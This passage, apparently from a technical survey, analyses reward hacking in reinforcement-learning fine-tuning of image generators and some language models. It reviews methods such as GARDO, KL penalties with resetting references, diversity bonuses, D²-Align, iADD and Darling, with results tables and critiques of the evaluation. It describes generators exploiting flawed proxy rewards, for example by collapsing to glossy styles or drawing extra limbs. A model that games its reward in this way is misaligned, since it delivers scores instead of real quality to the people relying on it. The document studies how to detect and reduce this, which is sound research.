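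He and colleagues let the 10% share vary. They multiply it by 1.1 when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds every average in a window of 20 earlier ones, and by 0.9 when it falls below all of them. However, without tied scores, win rates under any scorer average exactly one half, so the average U of a complete batch is always zero. Only ties can change that average, and they are weak evidence of exploitation. In practice the share stayed around 10%.

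A pass/fail check produces many tied scores, which also changes what the gate does. When every image for a prompt passes, their proxy win rates are equal. U is then highest for the images that the other two scorers rank lowest, so the gate in effect picks out unattractive images.

### A KL penalty with a moving reference

GARDO leaves the reward unchanged and adds a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.04, to the loss for the suspect images, whereas a conventional uncertainty penalty would subtract U from the reward. Training with GARDO can therefore still reinforce a suspect image, but the KL penalty pulls the generator back towards the reference model's behaviour on that image.

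GARDO also resets the reference model to the current generator whenever the KL loss exceeds a small threshold, and at least every 100 steps, so a 2,000-step run resets it about twenty times or more. He et al. argue that a fixed reference eventually blocks improvement. But immediately after a reset the two models are identical, so the penalty has no effect, and from then on it keeps the generator close to what it had already learned, including any exploit.

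Suppose that, in the three-output example, the gate applies the penalty only to the exploit E and not to A or B, with β = 0.04, and that training reaches the optimum before each reset. In the first round, E's share rises from 2% to 9%, compared with 28% when the penalty applies to all three outputs. E's share then reaches 40% in the round after the first reset and 100% in the round after the second. Real rounds are far shorter, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show that a gated penalty with resets sets no fixed limit on how far an exploit can spread.

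In the first round of that example, A takes the other 91% and B disappears. Once the gate has exempted B from the KL penalty, nothing prevents this loss, which is a reason for GARDO to include a separate diversity objective.

### Multiplying by the distance to the nearest picture

GARDO's diversity objective uses the novelty score described earlier, multiplying each positive advantage by the image's distance from the nearest other image in its group. Each group contains 24 images for the same prompt, and GARDO measures the cosine distance between their embeddings from DINOv3, a vision network that represents image content.

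He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the reward of varied, high-quality images. As printed, though, the formula usually shrinks positive advantages, because cosine distances between images generated from the same prompt are mostly well below 1, and neither the formula, the list of settings nor the pseudocode rescales them. The average distance between the original generator's images is 21.84 on the paper's scale, which presumably means 0.218. The average distance to the nearest neighbour must be smaller, so a typical positive advantage would shrink by more than three quarters. All 24 training images also start from the same initial noise, which probably makes them even more alike.

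If two images have advantages of +1 and nearest-neighbour distances of 0.2 and 0.1, and a third image has an advantage of −1, the adjusted advantages are +0.2, +0.1 and −1. Training then reinforces the more unusual good image twice as strongly as the other, as intended. But it now mainly makes poor images less likely, instead of making the best ones more likely. This shift could preserve variety by itself, because probability taken from poor images can spread over many good ones.

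Removing the novelty score from GARDO therefore changes both the novelty weighting and the overall scale of the positive advantages. The ablation by He et al. compares the full method only with a version that leaves out the adjustment altogether. A control run that multiplied every positive advantage by a constant such as 0.15 would show how much of the effect comes from novelty.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

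In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, on two rewards. These were GenEval, the object-detection benchmark used in the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, and the accuracy with which a text-recognition program could read requested words in the picture. The researchers then generated images for 200 other prompts and scored them with five "unseen" metrics.

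The next table gives most of the GenEval results after 2,000 steps. HPSv3 and PickScore are models of human preferences, and CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt. Higher is better in every column.

| | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
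| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, weak KL penalty, no standard deviation | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.5 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity objective | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Ordinary GRPO lowered HPSv3 by almost three points. GARDO reached the same GenEval accuracy but lowered HPSv3 by 0.43. The gated penalty and the resets account for most of this improvement, and the diversity objective accounts for the rest. The diversity objective also raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, which is higher than the model's diversity before reward training.

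GARDO compares less favourably with a weak KL penalty. Applying a penalty with a weight of 0.01 to every image gave an HPSv3 of 10.17, against GARDO's 9.27, and slightly better results on Aesthetic, ImageReward and PickScore, but a GenEval accuracy of only 0.81. A developer would choose GARDO if correct objects mattered most, but might choose the weak penalty if the look of the pictures did. The text-rendering experiment had the same trade-off. After 600 steps, the weak penalty gave a reading accuracy of 0.86 and an HPSv3 of 9.89, while GARDO gave 0.92 and 9.75.

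The penalty weights are not comparable because the run with the weak penalty did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. For rewards between 0 and 1, this standard deviation is at most 0.5, so omitting the division makes the advantages at most half as large and a given β at least twice as strong relative to them.

Comparing methods after a fixed number of steps also favours the faster one, since *Flow-GRPO* with a KL penalty did eventually reach an accuracy of 0.95. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that this generator's ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.03 and its PickScore barely changed, while its Aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25. Relative to each study's own starting point, GARDO did better on Aesthetic and slightly worse on the other two. The table of GARDO results is therefore better evidence that selective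 penalties save training time than that they improve the final pictures.

Longer training also weakened some of GARDO's protection. Between 600 and 1,400 steps on the text-rendering task, reading accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, ImageReward from 0.92 to 0.87 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These changes are small, and the table gives no margin of error, but they are consistent with a penalty that slows the drift without limiting how far it goes.

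GARDO's strongest result comes from a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, which adjusts the denoising network without calculating the probability of each step:

| | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty on every image | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
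| KL penalty on every image | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 5.23 | 1.10 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

With this algorithm, GARDO beat the full KL penalty on GenEval and HPSv3 together, even when the KL-penalised model trained for three times as many steps. GARDO's images were more varied than those from the alternatives, but their diversity was a third below the original generator's, whereas GARDO had increased diversity under GRPO.

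He and colleagues also tested whether training generalised by training generators to draw one to nine objects and then asking for ten or eleven. The original generator drew ten correctly only 1% of the time. GRPO without a KL penalty did so 28% of the time and GARDO 38%, although both had 77% accuracy on the trained task. For eleven objects, GRPO without the penalty scored 15% and GARDO 18%. Counting has a definite right answer, so these results are better evidence of a real improvement than a higher preference score would be. The experiment does not separate the contributions of the gate, the resets and the novelty score.

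### Dividing by the standard deviation

He and colleagues found that leaving out the standard deviation also helped on its own. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, illustrate the problem with two groups of four rewards:

- 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390
- 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369

Ordinary GRPO gives both groups the same advantages: −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The reward differences in the second group are a tenth as large and may be just noise, yet they affect training just as much. If GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the best image's advantage is 0.015 in the first group and 0.0015 in the second.

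In He and colleagues' GenEval experiment, this change alone raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91, recovering a small part of the three-point loss. It helped somewhat more with text rendering, where the Aesthetic score recovered about half of its fall and HPSv3 rose from 8.11 to 8.32. GenEval and reading accuracy each fell by only 0.01. He and colleagues conclude that the change is useful but not sufficient.

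Sun and colleagues go further by raising the size of each difference from the mean to a power greater than one, so that small differences count for even less. They then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps updates manageable without magnifying the noise in any one group. They trained generators on CLIPScore and HPS-v2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3, and tested them on GenEval, which was not used in training. On the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Dev, their method scored 0.67 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to images. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the power from that of the normalisation, because both were changed together.

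The argument for the power assumes that large advantages are mostly genuine, which a serious exploit violates. In the earlier group of one E, four As and three Bs, E's advantage is 17 times as large as A's. Squaring the differences makes it 289 times as large, so the exploit dominates the update even more. The method therefore suits a reward model with many small errors, but it amplifies the effect of a few large ones, which an uncertainty penalty is meant to reduce.

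### What GARDO's judges can show

GARDO uses Aesthetic and ImageReward to help choose which images to penalise, and both are also among the five "unseen" metrics. Neither is part of the reward, so the generator is not trained directly to raise them. But the penalty falls on images that rank low on these metrics, which gives GARDO an advantage on them over methods that do not use them.

The GenEval results are consistent with such an advantage. GARDO scored higher than the original generator on both reused scorers, but of the three scorers it did not use, only CLIPScore rose. PickScore fell slightly and HPSv3 fell by 0.43. The pattern did not hold on the text-rendering task, where GARDO matched or slightly exceeded the original on all three independent scorers after 600 steps. HPSv3 and PickScore deserve the most weight for judging GARDO's effect on picture quality, and both support the claim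 that it did much less damage than GRPO without a KL penalty.

These scorers can also miss the same flaws. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images. People had judged one image in each pair to be free of artefacts and the other to contain some, such as duplicated limbs or distorted objects. The researchers measured how often each scorer preferred the clean image, counting a tie as half.

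| Scorer | Preferred the clean image |
|---|---|
| MANIQA | 39% |
| Aesthetic | 42% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| HPS | 53% |
| ImageReward | 68% |

Aesthetic, one of GARDO's two auxiliary scorers, did slightly worse than chance on these pairs. If an exploit produces attractively coloured images of bodies with extra limbs, Aesthetic may rank them high, which would lower U and help them avoid the penalty. Those images would also raise GARDO's Aesthetic result. DeQA, which Liu and colleagues used to show that a KL penalty preserved image quality, did no better than chance on the pairs. It may still detect faults that the pairs did not test, such as blur or noise.

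The diversity results have a similar weakness. He and colleagues reward distance in DINOv3's embedding space and measure diversity as average distance in the same kind of space. The reward uses the nearest neighbour and the evaluation uses all pairs, but a change that moves DINOv3's embeddings without making pictures look more varied to a person would raise both. The diversity objective also raised the HPSv3 score from 8.61 to 9.27 on GenEval and from 9.22 to 9.75 on text rendering, so the extra distance probably did not come from noise or broken pictures. A different vision network, or people asked to sort the pictures, would provide a more independent measure of variety.

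U also depends on scorers that measure different things. GenEval checks objects, Aesthetic rates appearance, and ImageReward combines appearance with fidelity to the prompt. A picture of exactly three clocks against a blank, ugly background deserves a high score from GenEval and a low one from Aesthetic. Both scores can be correct, and more training data would not make them agree. The disagreement therefore reflects something that the proxy leaves out and the other scorers measure, rather than epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense.

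This may still be a useful signal. He and colleagues most wanted to keep picture quality from falling while the generator learned to draw the right objects, and a scorer of picture quality is a sensible way to detect such a fall. However, success on GenEval is weak evidence that the method would detect errors in a learned reward model. In their closest test of that ability, they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a model of human preferences. GRPO added unnecessary detail to the pictures, and GARDO did better on the unseen scorers. They present this experiment through charts and sample images and, as in their other tests, rely on automatic scorers to judge quality.

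*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) looks for weaknesses within the reward model without using other scorers. It perturbs both the image and the reward model's parameters during training, so that the generator gains less from narrow peaks in the reward. This is closer to estimating the reward model's own reliability, but a fault that affects a broad range of images would persist under such small perturbations.

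### Whether a KL penalty only delays exploitation

GARDO applies its KL penalty to images whose rewards it estimates to be uncertain, so its effectiveness depends partly on what that penalty can do. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, argue that the penalty mainly slows training. At similar rewards, their generators produced images with similar faults whether or not they were trained with the penalty. Generators trained on human-preference rewards settled on recurring colours and styles, while those trained on GenEval simplified or left out the background.

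Liang and colleagues describe this in a paragraph and give no scores for the runs with a KL penalty. NVIDIA researchers report a related failure in video generation. They used a much larger KL weight, and the divergence stayed stable throughout training, but later videos still contained unrealistic noise textures. They conclude that limiting this divergence is not enough. Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted much like early stopping also suggests this.

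In the *Flow-GRPO* runs on GenEval, however, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* reports higher scores with the penalty at the same accuracy of 0.95. ImageReward was 1.03 with the penalty and 0.44 without it, and PickScore was 22.37 against 21.16. The two generators should have scored about equally if the penalty had only delayed the damage.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) found that training with *Flow-GRPO* reduced the average distance between images for the same prompt by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. In a version trained without the KL penalty, every image had the same pale background, and different random seeds gave nearly identical compositions. The penalty evidently prevented the worst of this collapse, but even with it, the images lost much of their variety.

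The DiffusionNFT runs give some support to both positions. With a KL penalty on every image, GenEval accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.90 between 400 and 1,200 steps, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and ImageReward from 1.14 to 0.89. Liang and colleagues would expect this damage to grow as the reward rose. But the HPSv3 score of 10.04 was still far above the 5.66 of the generator trained without a penalty, whose accuracy was only slightly higher.

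The mixed evidence has a theoretical explanation. With a fixed reference model, the KL-penalised objective has a definite optimum, so a strong enough penalty limits exploitation. If the penalty is weak, the optimum can still be full of exploits, and training just takes longer to reach it. The type of fault also matters, because the penalty is better at preserving what the reward leaves out, such as the background, than at correcting the reward's own mistakes. GARDO's resets remove the fixed limit, so Liang and colleagues' warning applies more strongly to it than to *Flow-GRPO*.

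### Training on several rewards

Liang and colleagues instead propose training on several rewards at once. Their method adds a critic, a network that predicts the finished image's reward from a partly denoised version. The critic starts as a copy of the generator and works on the same noisy internal representation, which lets training give credit to individual denoising steps. Because the rewards have different scales, the critic has a separate output for each. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing a shared output with separate ones raised GenEval accuracy from 0.42 to 0.50 and improved the other two rewards.

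When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the generator often drew the requested objects with almost no background. Adding HPS, a preference score, restored fuller scenes in their sample pictures. They found that this reduced and delayed exploitation but did not end it, and they still recommend stopping training early.

The reported scores cannot confirm the improvement in quality, because they were all training rewards. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on GenEval, HPS and CLIPScore together gave a GenEval accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for training on GenEval alone. HPS was 0.31, compared with 0.36 when it was the only reward. These results show how well the generator balanced the three rewards, but without a held-out judge they cannot show whether other aspects of quality got worse.

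He and colleagues compared GARDO with a similar mixture, in which text accuracy made up 80% of the reward and Aesthetic and ImageReward 10% each. Text accuracy improved much more slowly with the mixture than with GARDO, although both methods use the same three scorers. The generator can increase its reward in the mixture by exploiting Aesthetic or ImageReward, but GARDO uses these two scorers only to decide where to apply a penalty, so the generator gains less reward by exploiting them.

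Hong and colleagues tested combinations of rewards with Janus-Pro, a one-billion-parameter image generator. Training on HPS made the colours more vivid but the objects less accurate. Training on Grounding DINO, an object detector, made the objects easier to detect but the scenes simpler and less attractive. Using both gave steadier, more moderate gains, although the colours remained oversaturated. Distorted and duplicated objects appeared under every combination, as one would expect if none of the rewards penalises such faults.

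They therefore built a reward that penalises artefacts. They took a general vision-language model and automatically refined its instructions, using about 200 labelled images, until it could distinguish clean images from those with artefacts. It ranked the clean image higher in 80% of the 202 pairs. Adding this reward to HPS training raised the realism score on WISE, a separate benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58. Adding it to training with both HPS and Grounding DINO raised the score from 0.48 to 0.58.

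The WISE scores also show how hard it is to detect exploitation with an automatic judge. The original Janus-Pro had a realism score of only 0.36, so by this measure training on HPS alone already made the pictures more realistic. But when Hong and colleagues looked at the pictures from that training, they found oversaturated colours, misshapen tennis rackets and people with extra limbs.

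## Experiments with diversity objectives in image and text generation

A generator that has trained less is usually more varied and less likely to exploit the reward model, whatever slowed its training. Any method that weakens the reward can therefore look like a defence. In the three-output example at β = 0.02, the entropy bonus raised the mean true reward from 0.14 to 0.31, but it also lowered the mean proxy reward from 0.98 to 0.96. A plain KL penalty with β at about 0.026 gives the same proxy reward and a mean true reward of 0.32. Two draws from the generator differ 49% of the time in both cases, so strengthening the KL penalty slightly would have had almost the same effect as adding the entropy bonus.

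The uncertainty penalty of 0.15 gives a final proxy reward of 0.90 and a final true reward of 0.89, whereas a plain KL penalty tuned to the same proxy reward gives a true reward of only 0.79.

Experimenters should compare generators at the same proxy reward and score them with a held-out judge to tell whether a diversity objective reduces exploitation. Matching the proxy reward matters less when one method beats another on reward, quality and variety.

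### A proof of collapse and a test along whole curves

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, plot reward against diversity for many settings of each method, so readers can compare the methods at any reward level. They first prove that, without a penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, because the average reward is linear in the outputs' probabilities. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking and conclude that the problem lies in maximising expected reward, not in faulty reward models.

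The proof is sound, but it concerns mode collapse and also holds for a perfect reward model. With E corrected to 0, the unpenalised optimum in the three-output example always produces A, which has the highest true reward. Jena and colleagues define reward hacking as producing only a very small set of images, so they count collapse alone as reward hacking.

The paper extends the argument to reward dropout, which switches off random parts of the reward model during training. Averaging over the random patterns gives another fixed reward, so the optimum still collapses. The same reasoning applies to every rule for combining an ensemble's scores, including one that subtracts disagreement, because each rule still gives every output a single number. Uncertainty penalties therefore cannot prevent collapse by themselves.

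For the experiments, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on the preference models PickScore and HPSv2. Their training method, DRaFT, passes the reward's gradient straight back into the generator. They tested three ways of keeping the generator close to the original:

- a KL penalty during training
- LoRA scaling, which shrinks the learned change in the network's weights when the user generates images
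- Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which mixes the predictions of the original and trained networks at each denoising step

In AIG, the trained network's share of the mixture is ((T − t)/T)^p, where t counts down from T to 0. With p = 2, this share is zero at the start, a quarter halfway through and one at the end. The idea is that early steps determine the composition, where the original generator is more varied, while late steps add the detail and style that the reward favours.

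To measure diversity, Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared their distribution with the original generator's. One of their measures, spectral distance, compares how far the images spread along each principal direction of a feature space. It ignores which directions those are, so that a change of style does not count as lost variety. But a generator that swapped the original's amounts of variation in colour and pose could also get a perfect score.

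With PickScore as the reward model, AIG kept the most diversity at a given reward on both generators. Its lead was smaller with HPSv2. Of the other two methods, LoRA scaling tended to do better with PickScore and the KL penalty with HPSv2.

These curves use the training reward to measure quality, so they show variety at a given proxy reward but do not test for exploitation. Two other results test for exploitation. The generators trained without regularisation scored consistently below the originals on CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Also, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing AIG with unregularised training, and favoured AIG for both quality and diversity. Since unregularised training had the higher proxy reward, this vote is good evidence that it had exploited the reward model. The voters did not compare AIG with a KL penalty at the same reward,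 so the vote does not show whether AIG protects against exploitation better than training less.

Jena and colleagues acknowledge that AIG relies on there being a good picture close to each one the original generator would have produced. This assumption is plausible for style but less so for the number or position of objects, and AIG did little to improve how well pictures matched their prompts.

### Entropy in preference training

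*SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2025) adds an entropy bonus to three methods that adapt Direct Preference Optimization to image generators. Its parameter γ corresponds to a weight of η = γβ in the earlier entropy-bonus formula. The paper uses γ = 3 for two of the methods and γ = 5 for the third. At γ = 3, the reference model's odds of 24.5 to 1 for A against E in the three-output example shrink to 2.2 to 1, and the reward has a quarter of its former influence.

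The next table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, without and with the entropy term. D3PO was trained on preferences from PickScore, SPO on preferences from a variant of PickScore, and Diffusion-DPO on human choices. Pixel distance is the root-mean-square difference between images for the same prompt, and it was 0.375 for the original generator.

| | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic | Pixel distance |
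|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 20.31 → 20.59 | −0.21 → 0.00 | 0.261 → 0.271 | 5.05 → 4.85 | 0.246 → 0.305 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.79 → 21.01 | 0.14 → 0.33 | 0.263 → 0.266 | 4.71 → 4.72 | 0.374 → 0.430 |
| SPO | 20.92 → 21.30 | 0.19 → 0.59 | 0.249 → 0.275 | 4.70 → 4.68 | 0.445 → 0.438 |

PickScore rose together with ImageReward and CLIP score, so weaker optimisation of the proxy does not explain the gains. Tuning might explain some of them, because Shekhar and colleagues chose γ and β for their own versions but ran the existing methods with default settings.

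Under ordinary D3PO, the images eventually became repetitive, noisy and distorted while PickScore kept climbing. With the entropy term, images from the same stage of training looked clean. A negative γ, which sharpens the reference distribution instead of flattening it, made training worse. The ordinary D3PO result is direct evidence of exploitation, since the proxy rose as quality fell, but it rests on sample images rather than a count of distorted ones.

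The diversity measures are weaker. Adding the entropy term to SPO slightly reduced pixel distance, although the ten participants in a user study found the images more varied. Shekhar and colleagues accept that they need a measure closer to human judgement. Pixel distance also responds to contrast and noise, which may be why ordinary SPO scored well above the original generator. Two of the paper's other measures calculate the entropy of the pixels within a single image, so an image of pure noise would score very high.

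### Preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a form of reward hacking they call "preference mode collapse", in which a generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as glossy portraits with the same face. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to reward models that consistently favour particular styles, compositions and colours.

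The paper's benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, with 800 each for facial identity, artistic style, layout and photographic tone. The prompts explicitly specify different attributes, and four scores measure how widely the resulting images vary. A low score usually means worse pictures as well as less variety, because a generator that produces the same glossy portrait when the user has requested a black-and-white one has failed to follow the prompt. The scores don't measure variety among repeated samples from one prompt, so a generator could do well on the benchmark while producing nearly the same image every time it received a given prompt.

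The table shows some of their results for FLUX.1 Dev. Every trained model in it was trained with HPS-v2.1 as a reward, and one also used CLIP score. Higher scores are better on every metric.

| | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval | Aesthetic | Style coverage | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.663 | 6.42 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.293 | 0.522 | 6.07 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
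| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.283 | 0.517 | 5.89 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP score as a second reward | 0.343 | 0.317 | 0.636 | 6.06 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.323 | 0.636 | 6.45 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Training with Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1 alone produced the highest proxy reward, but the model lost three quarters of its original style coverage and its GenEval accuracy fell from 66% to 52%. The same run therefore showed both reward exploitation and diversity collapse.

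The remedy, D²-Align, contains no diversity objective. HPS-v2.1 scores a picture by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Chen, Hu and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the inflated scores of glossy pictures. Instead of choosing words by hand, they learn a correction vector b:

- With the generator frozen, they find the b that gives its pictures the highest corrected score.
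- They add b to the prompt embedding e and subtract it from e, then rescale both results to unit length, giving e₊ and e₋.
- They replace the prompt embedding with e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋) and train the generator on the new similarity score.

Fitting b to pictures from the frozen generator probably makes the corrected reward favour pictures that resemble them. If so, D²-Align works partly like a KL penalty, though the experiments do not test this.

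D²-Align reached a lower HPS-v2.1 score than DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO did when they trained on that reward alone, so some of its advantage over them may come from optimising the proxy less. Adding CLIP score to Flow-GRPO's rewards lowered its HPS-v2.1 score to 0.343, the same as D²-Align's, which allows a comparison at matched reward. At that score, the two generators drew objects equally accurately, as measured by GenEval, but D²-Align had nearly twice the style coverage and a better Aesthetic score. The comparison is imperfect because the two generators trained on different sets of rewards.

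When D²-Align also trained on both rewards, its HPS-v2.1 score was 0.314, barely above the original model's 0.310. Its high diversity in this setting is much less informative, because a generator that had hardly changed would also have kept its diversity.

Correcting the reward restored some of the variety lost in these experiments, so the reward model's errors evidently caused some of the loss. This does not mean that rewarding variety would correct the errors.

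### iADD at matched reward and matched diversity

Neupane and colleagues' method, iADD, gradually trains more of the denoising steps and also searches during training. After five of 20 denoising steps, it splits each unfinished picture into four copies that continue separately. At steps 8, 12 and 16, it predicts how each copy will look when finished, scores the prediction with the reward model, and tends to duplicate promising copies and drop weak ones.

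The reward was CLIP score, which has known faults. For example, Neupane and colleagues mention that it can give a high score to cooked chicken beside a chessboard when the prompt is "chicken playing chess". Their main diversity measure was an Inception Score calculated from CLIP embeddings, so it shares some of the reward's faults. Because this score pools pictures from different prompts, it can also stay high even if each prompt always yields the same picture. A second measure, LPIPS, avoids this problem by averaging the perceptual distance between 24 pictures for one prompt.

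These are the results for prompts about animals doing unusual things:

| | CLIP score | Inception Score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 0.353 | 1.315 | 0.753 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 0.762 |
| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 0.769 |
| iADD combined with GRPO | 0.413 | 1.294 | 0.778 |

AIG has the highest Inception Score and the lowest reward, as one would expect from weaker optimisation. The result for iADD combined with GRPO is more informative because it outperforms DanceGRPO on every metric, although only by about 2% on LPIPS.

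Neupane and colleagues then compared methods that include a KL penalty. They say they measured diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38, and reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. They report a diversity of 1.300 and a reward of 0.380 for iADD, compared with 1.286 and 0.358 for DPOK, an earlier KL-penalised method.

The figures look more like readings from one checkpoint for each method than from two matched comparisons. If diversity falls as reward rises, iADD should have a reward above 0.38 by the time its diversity has dropped to 1.285. iADD's checkpoint is still better on both measures.

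They also conclude that the KL penalty made iADD more robust to reward hacking but weaker overall. The weaker performance is consistent with the scores, since iADD did slightly better on both reward and diversity without the penalty. They give no measure of hacking with and without the penalty to support the claim about robustness.

Their best test of exploitation used a generator of 3D bedroom layouts. The reward was for placing a TV stand in front of a bed, and the researchers compared methods once they had reached the same average reward. They then measured the share of objects that overlapped with others, which the reward ignored:

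- 54% for the original generator
- 63% for DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues
- 64% for B²-DiffuRL, which extends DDPO
- 59% for iADD

This comparison holds the proxy reward equal across methods and uses a geometric calculation instead of a learned judge. iADD did about half as much additional damage as the other methods. However, the damage was to a quality that the reward left out, and iADD has no explicit reward for variety, so the result is only weak evidence about diversity objectives in particular.

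In a separate image study, 40 raters chose iADD's output more often than DDPO's or B²-DiffuRL's. The study compared each method's best checkpoint, so the rewards differed.

### Rewarding different meanings in text

Li and colleagues' method, Darling, multiplies an answer's quality reward by the share of other answers in its group that a classifier labels as different in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug" and the other two differ from those and from each other, the first two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two each have a diversity of 1.

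When the two rewards are multiplied, the ranking of answers can depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Suppose the reward model gives a distinctive answer 0.9 and a common one 1.0, and their diversity scores are 1 and 2/3. The distinctive answer ranks higher, with a product of 0.90 against 0.67. If the reward model scored both answers 2 points lower, the distinctive answer would rank lower, with −1.10 against −0.67.

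Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 real user prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model for quality. They used two held-out judges. GPT-4o compared answers on the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard benchmarks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged creative writing on EQ-Bench. They measured diversity with NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct meanings among several answers to one prompt.

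Darling did better than ordinary GRPO with both judges. On EQ-Bench, which uses a chess-style rating, the smaller model's rating rose from 659 to 905 and the larger model's from 1,261 to 1,531. But Darling also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which improves quality without any diversity reward. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model separate the two changes:

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
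|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity (Darling) | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

The diversity reward added nearly three points on AlpacaEval with either form of normalisation. On creative writing, it added almost nine points with the usual division but less than one without it, well within the margin of error. Most of the recovered variety required both changes together. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, which are not about creative writing, Darling scored 31.1% and ordinary GRPO 33.9%, though their margins of error overlap.

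Rewarding answers with different meanings improved quality according to held-out judges, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. Weaker optimisation probably does not explain the whole result. When Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a generator's answers are, Darling gave a better combination of quality and diversity than GRPO across the range. They did not report how far the training reward and the judges' scores diverged, which would have measured exploitation more directly.

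The diversity results are less independent. The researchers trained their classifier on the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the generator may have learned what that type of classifier counts as different. One of their examples suggests how this could happen. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no explanation is needed. The original model answers "Amazon" four times. The Darling model names three shops in four answers, but ignores part of the request by following each name with a paragraph of reasons. It recommends Bellroy twice for different reasons, which Li and colleagues count as a meaningful difference.

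For mathematics, the quality reward was an exact check of the final answer. Across four competitions, Darling raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. These improvements in quality are real, but they are evidence of better exploration rather than of resistance to a faulty reward model, because no reward model was used to score quality.

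### Preventing noise from counting as variety

*DiverseGRPO* (2025) groups the images for a prompt into visually similar clusters and gives each image a bonus inversely proportional to the size of its cluster. If eight images form clusters of five, two and one, the image in the smallest cluster gets five times the bonus of each image in the largest. That image would get the same bonus whether it was a fresh composition or a failed picture, so only the separate quality score can distinguish the two.

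*Forty Shades of Blue* tries to exclude bad outputs before rewarding variety. Its language model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, and each answer's diversity reward depends on its distance from the most similar of the other five answers. Besides the quality minimum described earlier, the method penalises excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. The paper reports that without the language penalty, quality fell in some cases because the model began mixing languages.

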